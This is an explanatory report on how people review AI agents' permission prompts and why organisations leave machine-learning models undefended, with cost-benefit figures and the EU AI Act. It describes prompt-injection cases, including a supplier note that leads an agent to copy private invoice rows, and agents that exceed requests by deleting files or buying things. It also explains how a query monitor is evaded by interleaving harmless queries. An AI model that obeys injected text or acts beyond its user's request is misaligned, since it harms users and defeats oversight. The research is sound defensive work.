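Some attacks are also invisible. A reviewer can't see that a photograph's pixels have been slightly altered, but can still recognise a cat and notice that the model has called it something else. For images, it is therefore better to ask reviewers what the picture shows than whether it has been tampered with. This doesn't help when people can't do the task by eye, as with program files, or when a web page contains instructions that the browser doesn't display.

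### Habituation and the compliance budget

People respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brain forms a model of a warning when it first appears and compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention without deciding to.

Two experiments tested whether people pay less attention to repeated security warnings. In the first, participants looked at warnings on five consecutive workdays while a brain scanner and an eye tracker recorded their responses. Their attention fell as the warnings repeated and only partly recovered overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and heeded the permission warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed.

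Some participants saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, with an added symbol, a red background or a short animation, and their adherence fell much more slowly. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), such changes led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time. They are inexpensive for a software maker, but they only get people to look at a warning, which people may still not understand.

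People who are habituated to a message can also miss a change in its content. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its content. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Staff who review a detector's alarms face the same problem when nearly all the alarms are false.

People also decide, more or less deliberately, how much effort to put into security. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal burden of complying against what they would gain from it, and their compliance declined after a certain point. Beautement and colleagues treat willingness to comply as a limited budget, which an employer should use where it matters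 most. Seventeen interviews can't establish how large the budget is, but the idea explains why an approval prompt that takes only seconds can still be too much for someone who has already dealt with password rules, security training and a dozen other prompts.

Users of coding agents often avoid approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

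### How carefully people answer an agent's prompts

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do refuse some requests, but plans may contain more to object to than permission prompts do.

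A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study would measure. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

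Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code, who could lose real files. Having little at stake does less to explain the decline during the session, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

Anthropic also gave the 1,053 commands to a classifier that can stand in for the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had caught 6. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve every action would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Routine approval by an inattentive user therefore adds very little to a good automatic check.

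*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among developers. Of the 203 users of coding agents it surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. So a developer who reads every line of the finished program may still approve a command that reads a password file and leaves no trace in the code.

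Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to rely on awareness campaigns, though it probably doesn't mean that knowing about the danger makes people careless.

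In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said using an agent is pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What the prompt shows

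Even an attentive user can't judge an action from an approval prompt that leaves out the important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to see the earlier steps to know that the file contains what they wanted to keep private.

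The study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer decided whether to approve each of 12 requests, six of them harmless and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
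| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, plus a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The extra information accounts for most of the improvement. The sentence on the combined effect also seems to help, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two rows could still be zero. People took twice as long to answer the best prompt as the ordinary one, and with it they rejected harmless requests slightly more often. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than a real user would meet. People who see one dangerous request in a thousand will probably miss a larger share of them.

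How easily people can check an agent's output also matters. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people tasks to complete with agents that had been secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV influenced which job candidate the agent recommended. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of participants spotted anything odd. An alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious raised this to 25%. The alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% for web search answers, which are easy to check, but only from 9.3% to 15% for an email assistant that secretly leaked information. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing alerts, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

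Shell commands are especially hard to judge by reading. A developer might approve "make clean", which usually deletes temporary build files, without knowing that in this project it deletes something else. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs the command in a container it can restore to its earlier state, then keeps or undoes the result depending on what the command did. In tests, this reduced both harm and false blocks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless commands that had been paired with dangerous ones. The method suits changes to files, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

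### Asking less often

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, so the agent has to ask for permission only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. However, sandboxes need maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation.

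A classifier can handle many of the remaining requests. The one in Claude Code reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by the company's staff. Nearly all of the blocked actions were presumably harmless. A block rarely interrupts the user, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

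Outside testers found a much higher miss rate on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which 81% of the risky actions got through. Many of these were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check.

These miss rates are less contradictory than they look, because the classifier is good at recognising a dangerous command but often can't determine whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" may not expect the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user can quickly confirm whether they agreed to a command, so it makes sense to send ambiguous cases to them and leave the obvious ones to software.

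If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and the user spends 10 seconds on each prompt, reviewing them takes about 33 minutes. If a sandbox removes 80% of the prompts, the remaining 40 take less than 7 minutes at the same speed. The user could spend 30 seconds on each and still save about 13 minutes a day.

Showing fewer prompts certainly saves users time, but it may not make them review the remaining ones more carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If fewer prompts merely restored users to that level of attention, they would still approve about five out of six dangerous requests.

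People who get fewer prompts can even be less careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model decided which actions needed approval. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

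| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions carried out, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 2.8 |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 4.2 |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The difference may partly be because people who were sure to refuse had already chosen "never" and saw no prompt, but more unrequested actions also went through in total, so that can't be the whole explanation. Yan compared complete designs, so the study doesn't show that fewer prompts caused the approvals, and the participants had no real money or messages to protect. Even with these limits, the results show that an operator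 can't assume 40 prompts will get more careful answers than 200.

To test whether fewer approval prompts make users more careful, an operator can use Anthropic's method of occasionally asking users to approve a dangerous-looking action that will never run. If the share who refuse doesn't rise after the number of prompts falls, the change has saved time without improving safety.

### Approval for rare, irreversible actions

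Approval is most worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and nobody could undo it. A developer can use version control to reverse an agent's edit to a program, but usually can't reverse a payment, a public post or the deletion of the only copy of a file.

Suppose a careful decision takes 33 seconds, as in the best version of the prompt tested by Hossain and colleagues, and an employee's time costs $60 an hour. Each decision then costs 55 cents. If one new supplier account in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs $10,000 and employees catch three quarters of them, a prompt prevents $7.50 of losses on average. For routine file edits, if one in 10,000 does $50 of damage, the same prompt prevents less than half a cent of losses. Apart from the 33 seconds, these figures are invented, but the difference is so large that it doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

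People also seem more willing to look closely at serious actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted agents to stop and check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic now uses the classifier by default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

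In Yan's study, about a third of the people who had to approve every action still let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. Requiring more than a click is therefore safer for the most serious actions. For example, Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally, which is hard to do out of habit.

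The employee who confirms a supplier's account needs a similar step. A forged invoice can look exactly like a real one, so examining it for another 30 seconds won't help much. Calling the supplier on a number from an earlier contract is more useful, and a firm that adds a few suppliers a month has time to make the call.

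## Why organisations leave models undefended, and when that is reasonable

Surveys and interviews since 2020 have found that most organisations run their machine-learning models without any defence against evasion or poisoning. Often nobody is responsible for protecting a model or accountable if an attack succeeds. Some organisations have never considered these attacks, while others have considered them and decided to spend the money elsewhere, which can be the right decision.

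### What the people who build models say

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, whose work ranged from sales forecasting to military intelligence. Nearly half did not know about attacks aimed at the model itself. Only one had put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before release, and none monitored deployed models for attacks.

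Most of them did test their models, but not for attacks. They measured accuracy, and some asked colleagues to look for inputs that produced wrong answers. One offered a treat to anyone who could break his team's model. These tests mainly covered accidental errors in the input, such as negative numbers or unexpected formats. After release, some teams compared new data with the previous month's, which might reveal poisoning that changes the data noticeably but would miss a handful of altered inputs.

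Responsibility for protecting models was unclear almost everywhere. Several participants assumed that the security team or the IT department did it. One, who built models for a bank, called the security team the first line of defence but had never worked on a project with it. Data engineers often didn't know how others would use their data, and the people who trained the models often didn't know how the data had been collected. A poisoned example enters during collection and does its damage when the model is in use, so nobody in such a company sees every stage of the attack.

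Some participants knew about the attacks but misunderstood them. One company let customers query its models over the internet. Its engineer believed that only an intruder in the company's internal systems could fool the models with altered inputs, although any customer could have tried.

Participants also said that deadlines for other work left them no time to study defences, and one estimated that a company would need three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Asked how they would add a defence, many said they would look for a ready-made package or a feature of their cloud platform, but none knew of one. Such packages existed, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that contains 31 defences against evasion. However, a ready-made defence can fail against an adaptive attacker just as easily as any other.

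Lost accuracy was a serious objection to defences where it meant lost revenue. One participant said that a bank cares about accuracy because errors lose it money, so the security staff would have to adapt to the modellers. Another thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. Both positions are sensible. Choosing between them requires an estimate of what attacks would cost, and none of the participants' companies seems to have had one.

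Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website, and the participants were mostly men, aged 23 to 37. The interviews were meant to find obstacles, not to measure how common they are, so "one in 21" is not an estimate for the whole industry.

### Surveys before and since

Larger organisations had given similar answers three years earlier. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, a Microsoft study, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them large and in sensitive fields such as finance and health care. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but of the 25 that gave a usable answer, only three protected their models against these attacks. Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Some security analysts assumed that popular frameworks such as TensorFlow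 already resisted manipulation, and some companies that rented models expected the provider to protect them.

Reports of actual attacks are rare and often unclear. In a survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found that 24 (17.3%) had seen somebody get round an AI system. Only five of the descriptions were of evasion or poisoning, and two of those were about errors by self-driving cars that the respondents doubted anyone had caused deliberately. The clearest case was poisoning by insiders. People hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, so they stalled or sabotaged the work.

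The same survey suggests that organisations add defences in response to experience. Those that had suffered incidents, expected to become targets or had used AI for longer had more protective measures, while company size made no significant difference. Respondents who dismissed poisoning or evasion mostly said that outsiders had no access to the data, or that nobody would bother to attack.

Newer surveys don't show whether practice has improved. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals and found more concern among those with a background in security, but not among those with one in machine learning. The sample is too small to reveal a trend, and some of the participants were recruited at a 2023 conference. The complaint about missing tools is probably less valid now, at least for language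 models, because existing tools provide the measures in BSI's November 2025 guide.

### The case against robust models

Many attackers don't need the methods that robust models resist. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included researchers from Meta and Norton, argues that companies give these attacks a low priority for economic reasons. Its evidence includes the commercial phishing detector, where only a few of the pages it was undecided about were adversarial examples, and those were crudely made. The paper also quotes the head of AI at Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than altering one malicious file. Plenty of simpler attacks were already getting past Sophos, so he saw no reason to deal with this one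 first.

Outsiders also have less access to models than researchers usually assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what third parties could see and change. Of these, 48.1% said outsiders could not query their model at all. The strongest evasion attacks require both the model itself and the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% gave outsiders both. Weaker attacks, which need only the ability to submit inputs, were possible against 34.6% of the practitioners' models. Eight of 11 published attacks of this kind needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but most of the models that accepted queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

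The figures on poisoning are less reassuring. Only 6.6% of respondents gave outsiders direct access to their training data, but many trained partly on public data, and 48.1% fine-tuned somebody else's model. Grosse and colleagues considered many published attacks unrealistic because they alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but two years later Souly and colleagues needed to poison only a tiny fraction of a percent.

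*The arithmetic of a less accurate model*

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the errors that a robust model prevents with the ones it adds. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles ordinary inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The two models then cause equal losses when:

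*z* = *A* × *p*

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if making it robust costs nothing.

Real robust models handle attacks much less well than this assumes. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of the same image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version correctly classified 93.07% of unaltered photographs and 2.25% of those altered with the PGD attack. The adversarially trained version scored 82.60% and 51.59%. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 photographs are attacks. The robust version then makes about 104 more mistakes on ordinary photographs and prevents about 5 successful attacks. It is worth using only if a successful attack does more than 21 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If only 1 photograph in 1,000 is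 an attack, a successful attack has to do about 212 times as much harm.

An attack on an app that sorts holiday pictures is unlikely to be 21 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, but an attack on a lender may well be. When a model wrongly approves an honest applicant, the lender can usually recover some of the money, whereas a fraudster may have moved all of it abroad by the next day. Raff and colleagues accept this, and recommend robust models for banks and others whose attackers stand to gain a lot, for governments and their suppliers, and for companies whose models other companies build into their products. They also make an exception for antivirus programs such as Cylance's, because anyone can buy a copy and practise attacking it.

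*Attackers with unlikely access*

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers expect a defence to be almost perfect while assuming attackers have access they would seldom get. One example is a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to read a record unnoticed and has a copy of the detection model. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker is assumed to know of about 25,000 of the week's roughly 82,000 access requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests. Somebody in the IT department might have as much access as the attack assumes, but could probably bypass the detector.

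This is a fair criticism of the attack, but adaptive testing is still necessary. Testers who give the attacker full access find out what the model can withstand by itself. The operator still has to find out how much access a real attacker would have, and can often reduce it.

### Measures outside the model

Rate limits slow down attackers who don't have a copy of the model, because they usually have to query it many times. If an attack takes 1,000 queries and the operator allows each account 20 a day, the attack takes 50 days with one account but only one day with 50. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the operator checks new accounts. It may also get in the way of legitimate customers who send a lot of queries.

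An operator can also look for long runs of similar queries, because an attacker typically submits the same image repeatedly with small changes. Eykholt and colleagues tested a monitor called Blacklight, which stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one closely resembled any of them. They ran each attack 100 times, and without the monitor every run succeeded. With the monitor, an attack that needs only the model's outputs succeeded 24 times against the ordinary classifier and 13 times against the adversarially trained one. PGD succeeded 41 and 7 times respectively. The monitor worked better with the adversarially trained classifier because fooling that classifier took more steps, which gave the monitor more chances to detect the attack.

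A patient attacker can get round the monitor by sending harmless images between the suspicious ones. With 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack steps, PGD's successes against the robust classifier rose from 7 to 25, and with longer gaps almost every attack succeeded. Spreading the queries over several accounts would also help the attacker, unless the monitor compares all users with one another. The monitor doesn't help against someone who has their own copy of the model. Its main benefit is to force other attackers to spend more time and money, and to guess how long its memory is.

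In a fraud that began in 2018, criminals deceived a Chinese tax authority's face recognition system and collected $77 million with false invoices. They animated stolen photographs with a deepfake app and fed the result into the verification app through a modified phone. A robust model would probably have made little difference, because such models are built to resist slightly altered images and these were good likenesses of real people. Raff and colleagues suggest registering users in person and giving each a cryptographic key to sign with. This requires every honest user to visit an office once, which is a lot to ask of people using a shopping app but reasonable for people claiming large sums from the state.

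Berghoff and colleagues recommend adding sensors to biometric systems to detect fakes. A depth sensor, for example, can distinguish a face from a picture on a screen. This works at a border gate, where the authority owns the equipment. It would have helped much less against the tax fraud, because the criminals controlled the phone and could have faked the depth data too.

An operator can run several models and take a majority vote, or raise an alarm whenever they disagree. Suppose that each of three models gives the attacker's answer for 30% of attacks, and that their failures are independent. A majority vote then lets through 21.6% of attacks, while raising an alarm at any disagreement lets through 2.7%. But if each model is also wrong on about 5% of ordinary inputs, at least one will be wrong on about 14% of them, and most of those cases will cause a false alarm. The protection is also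 weaker in practice, because an input that fools one model often fools others. Berghoff and colleagues therefore advise using different kinds of model trained on different data, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it.

Berghoff and colleagues argue for combining different kinds of measures, because adaptive attackers may get past any single published defence. Laws can deter some attackers. An organisation can check the backgrounds of people who work on sensitive models, and sign the data and models at each stage of development. Defences inside the model are the last layer. Facebook's spam protection is also layered. A post passes through checks for automated behaviour and improper access before a model classifies its content. Spammers may not learn which check stopped a post, or may learn only after a delay, which makes it hard for them to know what to change.

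Each layer also adds false alarms and maintenance, so more layers are not always better. But many organisations already have the first few, because they need account checks, rate limits and logs to handle ordinary fraud and overload. Extending these to a model usually takes much less work than making the model robust, and it doesn't change accuracy on clean inputs.

### Three replies

Criminals prefer simple tricks only as long as those tricks are the easiest option. Berghoff and colleagues warned in 2020 that attackers would turn to AI-specific attacks once defenders had blocked easier ones. Raff and colleagues agree, and want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. Automation can also make AI-specific attacks easier, even if defenders do nothing. The head of AI at Sophos based the argument on the high cost of building a tool for varied attacks, but automated attackers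 such as PISmith and GPT-Red now do much of that work when the target is a language model. A company that decided in 2022 not to defend a model should therefore not assume that its reasons still hold.

The shortage of known incidents is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks, so most would have learned of one only if it caused obvious damage. The phishing study is stronger evidence because somebody examined the pages, but it covered only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it left out any page altered well enough to be confidently classified as harmless.

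Public records give an incomplete picture of attacks on AI systems. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with figures updated in June 2025. Five relied on research papers or news reports, and the only one that used anonymous reports had 32 entries. Companies have reason not to disclose attacks, because outsiders often can't verify one without seeing the model or its data, which the company may regard as trade secrets. The OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields, but none covers who the attacker was or what weakness they used.

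The third reply is that attackers can write to a language-model agent in plain words, without gradients, a copy of the model or thousands of queries. Outsiders may be unable to query an office's mail assistant directly, but anyone who knows an employee's address can send text that the assistant will read. The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so its reassuring figures on access don't apply to agents. The case for doing nothing is weakest for agents, and the most dependable protection, limiting what the agent may do, doesn't require a robust model.

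### Comparing the loss avoided with the cost

A defence is worth its price if the losses it prevents in a year are greater than what it costs in a year:

share of losses prevented × expected yearly losses without the defence > yearly cost of the defence

Suppose a company's model makes a million decisions a year. Adversarial training would lower its accuracy by one percentage point, causing 10,000 more mistakes a year. At €20 each, these would cost €200,000. The defence would stop 60% of attacks and, for simplicity, would have no other costs.

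A defence that costs €200,000 a year and prevents 60% of the losses from attacks breaks even when those losses would otherwise be about €333,000 a year (€200,000 / 0.6). If the losses would be €150,000, the defence prevents €90,000 of them and leaves the company €110,000 worse off. If they would be €500,000, it prevents €300,000 and the company gains €100,000.

*Which estimate matters most*

The company can measure the lost accuracy before it decides, and it can estimate from past fraud what one successful attack costs. It usually knows much less about how many attacks to expect. Suppose its best guess is 14 successful attacks a year without the defence, at €25,000 each. The defence would then prevent €210,000 of losses and leave the company €10,000 better off. The table varies each estimate while keeping the others fixed.

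| Estimate | Low value | High value | Yearly gain or loss at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks a year without the defence | 2 | 50 | –€170,000 | +€550,000 |
| Loss per successful attack | €15,000 | €35,000 | –€74,000 | +€94,000 |
| Share of attacks stopped | 40% | 80% | –€60,000 | +€80,000 |
| Yearly cost of the defence | €150,000 | €250,000 | +€60,000 | –€40,000 |

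The number of attacks makes by far the largest difference because its range is wide, which is realistic for a company that has never looked for attacks. The share of attacks stopped may also be less certain than assumed in the table. Meyers found that common measures of robustness are poor indicators of how a model performs against real attacks.

A record with no observed attacks narrows the range of plausible attack rates only if somebody would have noticed an attack. Suppose the company has seen none in three years. If its staff would have noticed every successful attack, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one a year, which is far too low to justify the defence. If they would have noticed only one attack in 20, the limit is about 20 a year, or €500,000 in losses, and the defence might be well worth its price. If nobody was looking, the record provides no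 evidence about attacks that leave no obvious damage.

It therefore makes sense to pay for monitoring before robustness. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they find no attack among 3,000, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of decisions. This is useful for a spam filter, where attacks are frequent and each does little harm. It does not help in the example, where 0.1% of a million decisions a year is 1,000 attacks and the break-even point is about 13. For rare and expensive attacks, the company would learn more by tracing the cause of every large loss and logging queries to detect repeated, similar ones.

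*Cheaper measures first*

The order in which a company adds defences matters too. Suppose that attacks cost it €500,000 a year, and that account checks and rate limits would stop half of those losses for €30,000, leaving €250,000. Adversarial training, at €200,000, would have been worthwhile on its own, but it could now prevent only 60% of the remaining losses, or €150,000. The company should adopt the cheaper measures and leave the model as it is.

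By this reasoning, deploying no defence is often correct. A factory may use a model to forecast its demand for spare parts, train it only on its own records and show the forecasts only to its purchasing staff. Outsiders cannot submit inputs or reach the data, and a bad forecast leaves the factory with a few surplus parts. A defence with any noticeable drawback would not be worth using there. If the factory later connects the same model to orders that customers enter on a website, it should redo the calculation.

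Average losses are a poor guide when a single attack could ruin the company. Suppose a firm has a 1% chance each year of losing €10 million, which is more than it owns. The expected loss is €100,000 a year, so a defence that removes 60% of the risk for €200,000 fails the test. The owners might still buy it, for the same reason people insure their houses. The rule also leaves out losses that fall on somebody else. If an attack on a hiring model costs an applicant a job, the company that runs the model may lose nothing.

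### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law can make companies take such losses into account. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The attacks it names include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks "where appropriate", and their security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

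This wording doesn't oblige every provider to train a robust model. A provider could argue that signed data, account checks and monitoring are enough for a particular system, or that outsiders can't reach it. But it can't ignore the question, because the Act also requires providers to document their risk assessment and describe their security measures. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. Once the duty applies, a company can use the cost comparison only to choose between measures that satisfy it.

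Most models fall outside Article 15, which applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems that select job applicants, grade exams or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices. Spam filters and sales forecasts are not included. The Act also exempts financial fraud detection systems from its rule on credit scoring, so a bank may have a legal duty to protect the model that rates its borrowers but not the one that detects stolen cards.

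Providers also have more time to comply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

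The European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards explaining what "appropriate" means in practice. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the postponement that November. The planned standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282, was still a draft then. Without an accepted standard, a provider has to choose its own measures and be ready to justify them to a regulator.

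The Act will do little to show how often attacks happen. Bieringer and colleagues point out that it requires AI incidents to be reported based on the harm they cause, not on whether an attacker was behind them. A successful attack that does no serious harm need not be reported, and a report of serious harm may not explain how the attacker got in.
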